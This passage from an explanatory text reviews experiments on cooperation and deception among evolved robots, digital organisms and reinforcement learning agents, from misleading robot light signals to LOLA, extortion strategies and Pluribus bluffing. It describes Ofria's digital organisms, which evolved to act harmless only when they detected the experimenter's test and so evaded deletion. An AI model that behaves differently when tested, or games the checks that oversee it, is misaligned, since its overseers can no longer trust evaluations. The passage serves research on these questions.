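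The experimenters varied how related the robots in a colony were and how robots were selected to breed. Each colony was either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program bred either from the best fifth of all individuals or from the members of the best fifth of colonies. Selecting whole colonies resembles a shared reward, because a robot's chance of breeding then depends on its colony's performance. Each combination ran in 20 separate populations, and control populations evolved with the robots' lights disabled.

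| | Colonies of clones | Colonies of unrelated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Best colonies breed | Honest signals, at the food or at the poison | Honest signals, at the food or at the poison |
| Best individuals breed | Honest signals, at the food or at the poison | Misleading signals, and lower scores than without lights |

Clones in the colony-selection treatment lit up at the food in 12 populations and at the poison in the other eight. Robots drove towards the blue light in all 12 populations that signalled at the food, and away from it in seven of the eight that signalled at the poison. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, but no population switched to it in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changes its signal before the others change their response only confuses them. In the other two honest treatments, four populations did switch.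 Populations that signalled at the poison in those treatments did so much less consistently, lighting up 18% and 24% of the time they were there, compared with 82% for the colony-selected clones.

Clones signalled honestly even when individuals competed to breed. Hamilton's rule would suggest this, since a clone that loses its place at the food loses it to a robot with the same genes. When unrelated robots competed in the same way, they tended to emit blue light far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of those populations, the robots still drove towards blue light.

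Floreano and colleagues offer an explanation for this odd result. Early on, robots flashed at random, but those that found the food stayed there, so the arena was brightest around the food and following the light helped other robots find it. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away from the food. If this is right, the behaviour was functional deception. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits with receivers slowly adapting.

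The designers supplied the lights, the cameras and the shortage of space, but they did not reward any use of the light or give it a meaning. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review of the field, says the scenario "did not especially encourage communication". Few experiments with larger artificial agents can isolate a cause as clearly as this one, which used the same arena and scoring in all four treatments. The difference between honest and misleading signals must therefore come from the breeding scheme.

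### Going dark at the food

MIT Technology Review's *Robots evolve to deceive* (2007) covered the first experiment. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* covered a follow-up and compared the robots to animals whose tactics range from camouflage to "flat-out lies". The robots in the follow-up mostly stopped giving information away rather than lying.

For this follow-up, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, took unrelated robots selected as individuals, again ten to a group with room for eight at the food, and bred 20 populations for 500 generations. They needed a measure of how far the blue light gave away the food's position. At each moment they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained, and they recorded the shares of time p₁ to p₄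 that the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. The information in the light is

I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

This index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if, for example, it is always in the brightest quarter or always in the darkest. It therefore measures how predictable the relation between light and food is, not whether brighter light means food.

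In a preliminary experiment, the researchers made the robots flash at random. Within a few generations, the light still came to indicate where the food was, because robots that had found the food stayed beside it and flashed there. Biologists call information given off by accident like this a cue, whereas a signal evolved because of its effect on others.

The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. The information it gave about the food's location peaked at generation 16 at about 0.12, roughly what you would get if the food were in the brightest quarter a little over half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other quarters. Robots drawn by the light crowded around the food, which made lighting up there a disadvantage, and the information fell steeply until about generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than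 near the poison. Their attraction to blue light kept rising until about generation 36, some twenty generations after the light had started to become less informative.

A robot needs only a strongly negative connection from its food sensor to its light to turn the light off at the food. In the two-box game described earlier, this corresponds to keeping quiet rather than pointing at the empty box. Mitri's *The evolution of communication in robots* likewise describes the outcome as the suppression of inadvertent cues.

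Some of the behaviour may still have been misleading. Robots kept flashing in other parts of the arena, and any robot that followed those flashes wasted time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of anecdotes with many co-authors, including Mitri and Keller. It reports that some robots came to give what would be a false signal, lighting up at the poison after others had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food. It also mentions another case of concealment, in which robots kept their lights on at the food but drove behind it, out of the others' sight. This last story comes from a personal communication and has no figures.

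The robots never completely stopped lighting up at the food, which Mitri and colleagues attribute to a feedback loop. As the light becomes a poorer guide to food, robots gain less by following it. Once few robots follow it, a robot that lights up at the food attracts hardly any others and loses little, so selection against lighting up weakens until it only offsets new mutations that restore the behavior. The direct evidence for this loop is modest. Selection against light at the food was stronger when robots responded more to light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

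The researchers also checked whether mutation alone kept the information from disappearing. Halfway through, they cut the mutation rate a hundredfold. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the amount of information did not fall, because better foraging had put more robots at the food.

Most robots in the final populations concealed the food's location, but behavior varied widely. About 62% never lit up near the food, while 11% did so more than half the time. Nearly a third avoided blue light, and over a third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

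### Reliable signals among relatives

The first experiment compared only groups of clones and groups of unrelated robots. In 2011, Mitri, Floreano and Keller also tested intermediate levels of relatedness in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. They ran 30 populations at each of five levels from 0 to 1, creating the intermediate levels by mixing clones of different robots within a group. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food, and the researchers always bred from the best individuals.

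Signals became more reliable and groups scored more points as relatedness rose; the correlation between relatedness and reliability was 0.58. To test whether the signals caused the better scores, the researchers bred other populations that could not see blue light. Relatedness made no significant difference to these robots' scores, so the advantage of living among relatives came from signalling.

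Unrelated robots that could see the blue light scored lower than blind ones, which suggests that some of the light did more harm than good to robots that followed it. But deception may not explain the whole gap, because random mutations in the connections that carry signals about blue light can impair a sighted robot's steering but not a blind one's.

How often robots signalled was a poor measure of their honesty. Related robots lit up more at the food and less elsewhere, so they did not signal more often overall. The correlation between a population's signalling frequency and its score was 0.88 among clones and −0.49 among unrelated robots. When the researchers imposed a small penalty for using the light, frequency became a somewhat better measure of honesty, but it was still misleading at low relatedness.

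Bacteria that communicate chemically show the same pattern. In a selection experiment, *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found that lower relatedness led to a relative breakdown of signalling.

### A robot that could keep or share

An honest light at the food helps others, but its cost to the sender is hard to measure. Waibel and colleagues set the cost themselves. Eight robots the size of a sugar cube pushed food items to a white wall, and the controller had a separate output that determined whether the robot kept the credit for an item or shared it. An item that a robot kept earned it c. An item it shared earned it nothing and gave the other seven robots b between them, so a robot's score was

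c × (items it kept) + b/7 × (items the others shared)

Sharing therefore meets the definition of altruism, measured in points. It cannot have been reciprocity, because the controllers could not remember past interactions. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each combination, they bred 20 populations of 1,600 robots over 500 generations, making 500 populations in all.

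Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when r is greater than c/b. Results for three c/b ratios show how closely the robots followed the rule.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Predicted threshold for r | Observed share of food given away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Close to zero at r = 0, very high from r = 0.25 up |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Very low at r = 0, about half at 0.25, high from 0.5 up |
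| 0.75 | 0.75 | Low up to r = 0.5, about half at 0.75, high at 1 |

The experiment tested only five levels of relatedness, so it gives a range for each threshold, not an exact value. At the lowest c/b, the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. The evidence is better where r equals c/b. There the rule predicts no pressure for or against sharing, so sharing should stay near its starting level of one half on average but drift up in some populations and down in others. This happened, and the standardised variance between populations was more than ten times as large as in the other treatments.

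### Whether the sharing was built in

A sceptic can object that the designers built the result into the experiment. They gave the robots a switch for altruism, fixed b and c, made the payoffs additive, and set r by cloning. Those conditions determine algebraically which robots leave more offspring, so the simulation only carries out the calculation.

The score does not include relatedness, though. Relatedness affects the results only through which robots share a group, and altruism had to evolve through selection on random mutations to 33 connections. Waibel and colleagues point out that applications of Hamilton's rule usually assume that each mutation has a small effect, does not alter several traits at once and has an effect that does not depend on other genes. The robots violated all three assumptions. In tests on two of the treatments, over 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging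 performance by more than a quarter, some affected both foraging and sharing, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on the variant at another gene. The rule still predicted correctly when altruism would evolve. Waibel told the Los Angeles Times, in *Simulation upholds a theory of natural selection* (2011), that the close fit surprised him, and the mathematical biologist Troy Day, who was not involved in the study, found the data convincing.

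This answers part of the objection, because complex interactions between genes could have kept selection from reaching the predicted outcome but did not. However, the additive payoffs excluded the disputed cases, in which the benefit of helping depends on what the partner does. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that interactions between genes within one robot are conceptually similar, but that analogy does not test those cases.

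Martin Nowak, a Harvard biologist who has written against Hamilton's rule, had a different complaint. According to MIT Technology Review, he said the study "tells us nothing" about whether the rule makes correct predictions in real biological systems. This objection matters to biologists, but much less to anyone who wants to know how artificial agents behave.

An earlier experiment by the Lausanne group had no sharing switch, so that criticism applies less to it. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an arena with small and large tokens. One robot could push a small token to earn a point for itself, while a large token took at least two robots and earned a point for everyone in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens,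 and related ones pushed the large tokens together at the expense of their own scores. The designers still chose the payoffs, but the robots had to help by moving around and working together.

Related agents do not always evolve to cooperate. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* paired simulated hunters with their own clones in a stag hunt, where it takes two to catch a stag, the more valuable prey. When the population began by hunting hares alone, it evolved to cooperate in only 4 of 30 runs. From a random start, stags became the main prey in 12 of 30. Clones have no conflict of interest, but they still have to go after the same stag at the same time. A mutant that goes after a stag before its relatives have evolved to do the same catches nothing.

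Unrelated robots can also evolve to actively avoid helping each other. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* measured how often robots helped by accident, when they could not see their partner. After 500 generations, unrelated robots that could see their partner helped less often than this accidental baseline. Without the baseline, an observer might have mistaken their occasional help for slight altruism.

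### Organisms that played dead

In the robot experiments, the agents deceived or helped each other. In a case that Lehman and colleagues describe, the deception targeted the experimenter's own test. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations without improvements in copying speed confounding the results, so he tried to block those improvements. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

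Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so that organisms could not tell the two apart. Copying rates still rose, but less. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without revealing its speed, and survivors could use the task afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment.

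Playing dead satisfies the functional definition of deception because it led the receiver to mistakenly let the organisms survive, and the behaviour spread as a result. The receiver was a measuring program with no beliefs, and the organisms needed no concept of a test, only a response to particular inputs. Nobody had asked for concealment or explicitly rewarded it, but deleting every fast copier that was detected favoured those that escaped detection. This is a first-hand anecdote without replicates or published rates, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

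### Adaptation without individual learning

The controllers are small enough that we can ask fairly precisely whether an individual robot intended anything. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends to influence a receiver only if its behaviour depends in the right way on what the receiver will do. A foraging robot's light depends on its own sensors, none of which registers whether the other robots can see blue, so the robot would still go dark at the food if an experimenter blinded the other nine. Over generations, the behaviour did depend on the receivers, since populations of blind robots kept revealing where the food was while sighted ones stopped. This dependence came from selection, which has no beliefs or aims. The playing-dead organisms changed their behaviour within a lifetime, but only in response to inputs that happened to identify the test.

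The sharing robots are no better evidence for psychological altruism. A network with three hidden neurons and no memory cannot represent another robot's welfare, and the experimenters never claimed that it did. They showed that costly helping can evolve without any such representation.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to agents that learn by reward. Living among clones favoured honest signals in the robots, but self-play does not usually favour them in reinforcement learning agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning with individual rewards is therefore closest to the treatment in which unrelated robots were bred as individuals, the only one in which the signals became misleading.

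## Deep reinforcement learning agents that learn to cooperate

Deep reinforcement learning usually trains much larger neural networks than the evolved robots had. Its agents can also correct their own mistakes, which the robots could not do, and learn plans that take hundreds of steps. When each agent is rewarded only for its own score, training on a social dilemma usually ends in mutual defection, as the calculations for the prisoner's dilemma predict. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rewards, the learning rule or the partners agents train with.

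### Apples, wolves and selfish learners

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing a move called "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two simple video games without such a move, where agents have to learn cooperation and defection as ways of behaving. Two agents trained together in each game. Each learned from its own score and treated the other as part of the environment.

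In the game Gathering, an agent earns a point for every apple it picks up, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam at a rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter can take all the apples while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents shot often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed the rival for a long time. They shot much less when apples were plentiful.

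In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the distance made joint captures more common. In these captures, either the wolves met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by larger networks' ability to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, shooting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples peacefully, which requires little attention to the other agent. In Wolfpack, arriving together is harder than hunting alone. When the researchers matched trained policies against each other and tabulated the scores, both games often had the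 payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor γ, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting benefits the shooter only later, when it collects apples undisturbed. The theory of repeated games might not lead one to expect this result, because patience supports cooperation when partners answer defection with defection. These agents had not learned to do that reliably.

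None of this cooperation was altruism. A peaceful agent in Gathering may simply not have learned to aim, and joint hunting pays both wolves.

### Rewards that count other agents' points

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested groups of five agents in two harder games. In Cleanup, agents again earn a point per apple, but no apples grow unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, a job that earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. The chance per step is 5% with at least three nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so when agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. In both games, an agent can pay 1 point to fine another agent 50.

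Ordinary learners did badly in both. Hughes and colleagues then gave agents a reward based on an economic model of fairness by Fehr and Schmidt. If agent i scores rᵢ in a group of N, its reward is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term lowers the reward of an agent that is behind the others, and the β term lowers the reward of one that is ahead. Hughes and colleagues liken them to envy and guilt.

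With two agents, the formula reduces to the donation game's weight w on a partner's points. An agent that is ahead receives (1 − β) times its own points plus β times its partner's, so w is β/(1 − β), which is positive for β between 0 and 1. An agent that is behind receives (1 + α) times its own points minus α times its partner's, so w is −α/(1 + α). At α = 5, one of the values that worked best, an envious agent gains reward by giving up 1 point if its partner loses more than 1.2 points as a result, which easily happens with a fine.

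The best value for β was only 0.05, but the penalty it sets can build up over many steps. Because agents rarely score at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of recent points that faded gradually. If a total fades by 2.5% per step, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone else lowers its reward by 0.05 at once and, unless the others catch up, by about 2 in all before discounting, which is twice what the apple was worth.

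In Cleanup, groups of five "guilty" agents learned to have two members regularly clean the river, and they collected far more apples than groups of ordinary learners. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to prevent overpicking because it learned to fine the others, though the group lost a great many points to the fines. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra rewards, which suggests that the rewards worked partly by giving immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise appear much later.

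When enough others are cleaning, a cleaner could collect more apples by stopping, so its work is altruistic if we measure it in apples. The altruism is clearer in a smaller test, where one agent had all the apples and could press a button that moved its uneaten apples to another agent's room. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than ordinary ones, although doing so could only reduce their own supply. This meets the behavioural definition of altruism if we measure it in points, but the designers had written a reward for doing it. In another version, envious agents destroyed a richer partner's apples without getting any themselves.

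The agents penalized for earning more reward than others were also easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. A selfish agent could benefit from their cleaning without doing any, so they solved Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had the same penalty.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved the extra reward instead of writing it by hand. Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus the output of a small "reward network", which took every player's recent or expected points as input. Agents learned their policies within a lifetime, while the reward networks evolved more slowly. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Cleanup or Harvest.

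Evolution alone was not enough to produce cooperation in Cleanup, where agents without reward networks ended with a total reward of zero. When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, results were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Evolution favoured selfish reward networks, as Hamilton's rule predicts when helpers are no more likely than others to meet helpers.

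Two changes solved the problem. One was to place agents that had cleaned a lot in the same games, which plays the same role as relatedness. This produced high scores, but only when the agents also had reward networks. The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select these networks by the group's total score, while still selecting policies by each agent's own score. Groups then did about as well as those with the handwritten inequity aversion, even with random partners. Breeding from the best colonies had similarly favoured honest signals in the robot experiments.

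The evolved networks differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to receive extra reward when others collected apples, which amounts to a positive w. Harvest required a more complicated combination. The agents' concern for others' scores did evolve, since nobody chose these preferences in advance. But the researchers selected reward networks by how much the whole group earned, and they let every network see the other players' rewards exactly.

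Some designers simply set w themselves. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, a system that plays a video game between two teams of five characters called heroes. Copies of one neural network control the five heroes on a team. If a hero earns ρ, and the team's average is ρ̄, its reward is

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is called "team spirit". At τ = 0, each hero learns only from its own results, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. A hero's own points count for 1 − 0.8τ in its reward and each teammate's for τ/5, which gives the following values.

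| Team spirit τ | Weight w on one teammate's points | Teammate's gain that offsets losing 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The weight on shared team reward, τ, started at 0.3 and ended at 1.0. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted heroes to serve the team, but a low τ early in training gave each hero clearer feedback about its own actions. A fully shared reward would have mixed this feedback with the effects of its four teammates' actions.

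OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. These victories do not show how much team spirit contributed. In a smaller experiment, the researchers rewarded agents only for the outcome of the game, not for things like collecting gold or killing enemies. The agents still learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, so they did not need a separate reward for each act of teamwork.

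A hero that dies to help its team can lose points, but at τ = 1 it gains reward if its teammates gain more than it loses. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average from each hero's reward, so training favoured hurting opponents as directly as helping teammates.

### Anticipating what a partner will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, left the rewards alone and changed the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards that the agents can expect. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the rate of change as θ₁ or θ₂ changes. The update for agent 1 works as follows:

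1. An ordinary learner treats θ₂ as fixed and changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is the step size.
2. A LOLA learner predicts that its partner is about to take an ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
3. It estimates its own reward after this step as V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
4. It works out how changing θ₁ would alter that estimate, including the effect on the partner's step, and changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

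The added term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

The donation game shows what kind of helping this favours. Suppose A gives with probability u after B has kept its point and with probability u + k after B has given, while B gives with probability y regardless. Giving costs c and brings the other agent b. Over a long game, the average scores per round are

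A: by − c(u + ky)

B: b(u + ky) − cy

An ordinary learner in A's position finds that raising either u or k lowers its score, so it learns to stop giving. But B gains kb − c for each unit by which it raises y, and this depends on k. A LOLA learner's gradient for k therefore has an extra term, ηb(b − kc). With b = 3, c = 1, y = 1/2 and k = 0, the ordinary gradient for k is −0.5 and the extra term is 9η, so A learns to return favours if η is above 1/18. The extra term for u is zero because unconditional giving does not change what B gains by giving, so in this example LOLA encourages reciprocity but not altruism.

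Foerster and colleagues found much the same when both agents used LOLA. Across 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting, while LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in a grid game, even when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly, as in the basic version of LOLA.

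A LOLA agent earned more reward than its partner when the partner was an ordinary learner. LOLA has no built-in preference for fair outcomes, and cooperation between two LOLA agents depends on each being able to influence the other.

When it plays itself, LOLA also wrongly assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can fail to settle even at a stable solution. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this to agents that act as though their partners will comply. According to *LOQA* (2024), Stable Opponent Shaping combines LOLA with a more cautious method that has strong convergence guarantees.

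*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* replaces LOLA's calculation of the partner's next step with observation. Agents see long histories that reflect how the partner has changed through trial and error, and they learn from the rewards that follow. The method still divides agents into ordinary learners, which update often, and slower learners, which observe those updates. The paper's explanation of cooperation starts with extortion.

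The payoffs in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) make extortion easy to see. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects soon gets 0 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. A partner that learns from its own rewards will therefore come to cooperate, and the extorter will then average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

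When two extorters meet, each gains by cooperating a little more, because the other cooperates enough in return. Their attempts to extort each other can therefore push both towards full cooperation. On this account, agents need to practise against ordinary learners, which rewards extortion, and against other extorters, which turns extortion into cooperation.

### Varied partners and uncertain preferences

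Agents may be able to learn all this without a special learning rule if their training is varied enough, for example in what the agents care about. In Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), agents were randomly assigned preferences about each other's rewards and trained while uncertain what those preferences were. Reciprocity and team formation emerged. An agent that cannot tell in advance who shares its interests has good reason to judge partners by what they do. Because the designer supplied the concern for others during training, this is weaker evidence about purely selfish learners.

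Weis and colleagues kept every agent selfish and varied the partners. Each learning agent played half its games with another learner and half with a simple fixed player. Each fixed player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A game lasted 100 rounds, and learners received no label identifying their partner's type. Their networks had a memory of the game so far.

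The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. Neither method includes a formula for how the partner learns, and each agent's reward was only its own score.

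With both methods, over ten runs each, the learners came to cooperate with one another. Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to see whether it matters, ended in mutual defection:

- When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game which fixed player they faced, or that they faced another learner, cooperation collapsed. The agents no longer needed to work out from a partner's moves how to treat it.
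- When the researchers removed the fixed players, so that learners met only each other, cooperation collapsed as well. The agents then had little reason to learn how to adapt to different partners.

Both ablations left the payoffs and the selfish rewards unchanged, so the difference between cooperation and defection came from which partners the agents met and what they knew about those partners.

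Weis and colleagues then tested each step of the proposed explanation in turn. They first trained an agent only against players with fixed strategies. The agent learned to adapt in context, identifying its partner's strategy within a single game and moving towards the best response.

Next, they froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. It cooperated selectively, which led the frozen agent to adapt towards cooperation, and then took the larger share of the points. The frozen agent could be steered this way only because it adapted to its partner's moves.

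Finally, the researchers paired two agents that had both learned extortion. Within each game, the agents pushed each other towards cooperation, and the weight updates after each round of training strengthened this tendency until they cooperated most of the time. The full experiment combined these pressures. Early in training, learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds of a game and cooperated more later in the same game, as the explanation predicts.

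The evidence is less clear for A2C. The newcomer trained with it earned about 1.25 points per round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the other method, but apparently by a complicated strategy rather than regular extortion. When two such agents met, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. So with A2C, the last step, in which two such agents learn to cooperate, can fail, even though training with the full mix of partners did produce cooperation.

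This cooperation is reciprocity and requires no concern for the partner, because each learner gets 1 point per round instead of the 0 it would get from mutual defection. Weis and colleagues expect the same mechanism to matter for language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied data, but their experiments used small networks in a two-move game.

### An agent that cooperates and retaliates

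LOLA predicts how a partner will learn. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, instead have an agent estimate what its partner wants by imagining itself in the partner's place. The method uses a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from a combination of moves. Let Q(s, a, a′) be A's estimate when A plays a and B plays a′ in situation s. A also learns to predict B's reply, â, to each of its own moves. It then computes two values:

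cooperative value = Q(s, a, a′) + αQ(s, â, a)

defecting value = Q(s, a, a′) − αQ(s, â, a)

The second term swaps the roles, so that A uses its own Q-function to estimate how well B would do and never needs to see B's rewards. Here α is the weight on the partner's estimated reward, much like w, and has nothing to do with envy. The method assumes that the two players have the same moves and face a broadly similar game, but it still worked when the researchers gave the players different payoffs in the same order of preference.

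When two agents both used the cooperative value, they reached the best total score in the prisoner's dilemma and two other small games. They did better than QMIX, an algorithm that trains on the sum of both players' rewards. The cooperative agent did badly against PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from its own score. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, it averaged 0.7 points and PPO averaged 3.7. Judged by points, the cooperative agent was altruistic and PPO exploited it.

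Morri and colleagues therefore added retaliation. The agent tallies how far its partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent switches to its defecting policy for a set number of rounds, then returns to cooperation. The table compares the players' combined scores. "Pretrained" means the retaliating agent had already learned both policies, and "learning" means it learned them while playing against PPO. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the player who names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense.

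| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pretrained retaliator | PPO with a learning retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

PPO agents that defect against each other learned to cooperate when a partner's retaliation made defection unprofitable. They were still trained only on their own reward, so they cooperated in response to reciprocity. The retaliating agent is harder to classify as selfish or altruistic, because its cooperative policy gives weight to the other agent's estimated reward while its switching rule protects its own score.

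Retaliation was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Two PPO agents averaged a total of 14 points, a PPO agent paired with the retaliator 16, and a PPO agent paired with the agent that always used its cooperative policy 18. The results varied so much over five runs that this order is uncertain. The retaliator tried to freeze its partner with a beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other. The difficulty in this game was dividing up the work, and punishing a partner does not show it when to clean.

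### How much of the cooperation was engineered

A sceptic can say that the designers of all these experiments built in whatever cooperation required and then reported that it emerged. This is largely true of the experiments that altered rewards. An agent with a team spirit of 1 receives the same reward as its teammates, and an agent that loses reward for being ahead has a reason to give things away. Morri and colleagues also programmed the rule for when their agent retaliates. Foerster and colleagues criticised earlier methods for building in tit-for-tat directly, and their own method, LOLA, contains no instruction to reciprocate. However, LOLA explicitly calculates how to influence a partner, which ordinary learners do not do.

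Even where the designers supplied the motive for helping, the agents had to find the behaviour themselves. In Cleanup, two of the five agents learned to go to the river, though nobody had assigned them to it or specified when they should go. Learning how to help is a real achievement, but the designers had already determined why helping would be rewarded.

Weis and colleagues provide the best case for cooperation that agents learned themselves. The rewards were selfish, one of the two algorithms was standard, and the fixed partners used random strategies, so they were not models of good behaviour. Most of these partners probably did not make cooperation worthwhile. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return. If the partners had responded only to the learner's last move, about one in eight would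 have met that condition. They also responded to their own last move, so the true share may differ, but an agent could not have learned general kindness from playing with them.

The researchers still chose a repeated game, networks that could remember the whole game, and a half-and-half mix of partners. For A2C, they also searched over several training settings in each experiment and reported the best-performing ones. With another mix or a less careful search, the agents might have learned to defect, as they did in the researchers' own ablations. Selfish learners would therefore not learn to cooperate in every setting, although the designers did not have to reward cooperation or describe it to them.

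These agents also learned to cooperate conditionally. When they recognised a fixed player that did not respond in a tit-for-tat-like way, they mostly defected, including in games where the partner's cooperation would have made defection profitable.

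## Deep reinforcement learning agents that learn to mislead

The methods that taught agents to cooperate can also teach them to mislead, if misleading brings more reward. Such a result shows less when the game itself calls for deception. Playing poker well requires bluffing, and in games with a hidden traitor, the traitor soon loses if it doesn't conceal its role. Two players negotiating over how to divide books and hats have less need to deceive, and teammates who send each other maps have no need to until one of them starts acting in its own interest. In the board game Diplomacy, players often betray each other, but Meta tried to train its agent to be honest.

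### Bluffing without human examples

Pluribus is a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained it by self-play, starting from random play and with no human games to copy. After each simulated hand, the training program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less every other action would have won against the current copies of Pluribus. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and made actions with higher regret more likely.

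This is enough to produce bluffs. In the betting endgame described earlier, a player who bets $2 on a losing card against an opponent who calls 30% of the time gains 80 cents more on average than one who gives up. The program's regret for not bluffing therefore grows, and it bluffs more often. Its copies then do better by calling more often, which limits the bluffing.

During a match, Pluribus refines its strategy by searching ahead. It first works out how it would act with every hand it could have in that position, balancing these actions so that its bets do not reveal its cards, and then plays the move for its actual hand. A bluff is therefore part of a mixed strategy, a plan that assigns each action a probability.

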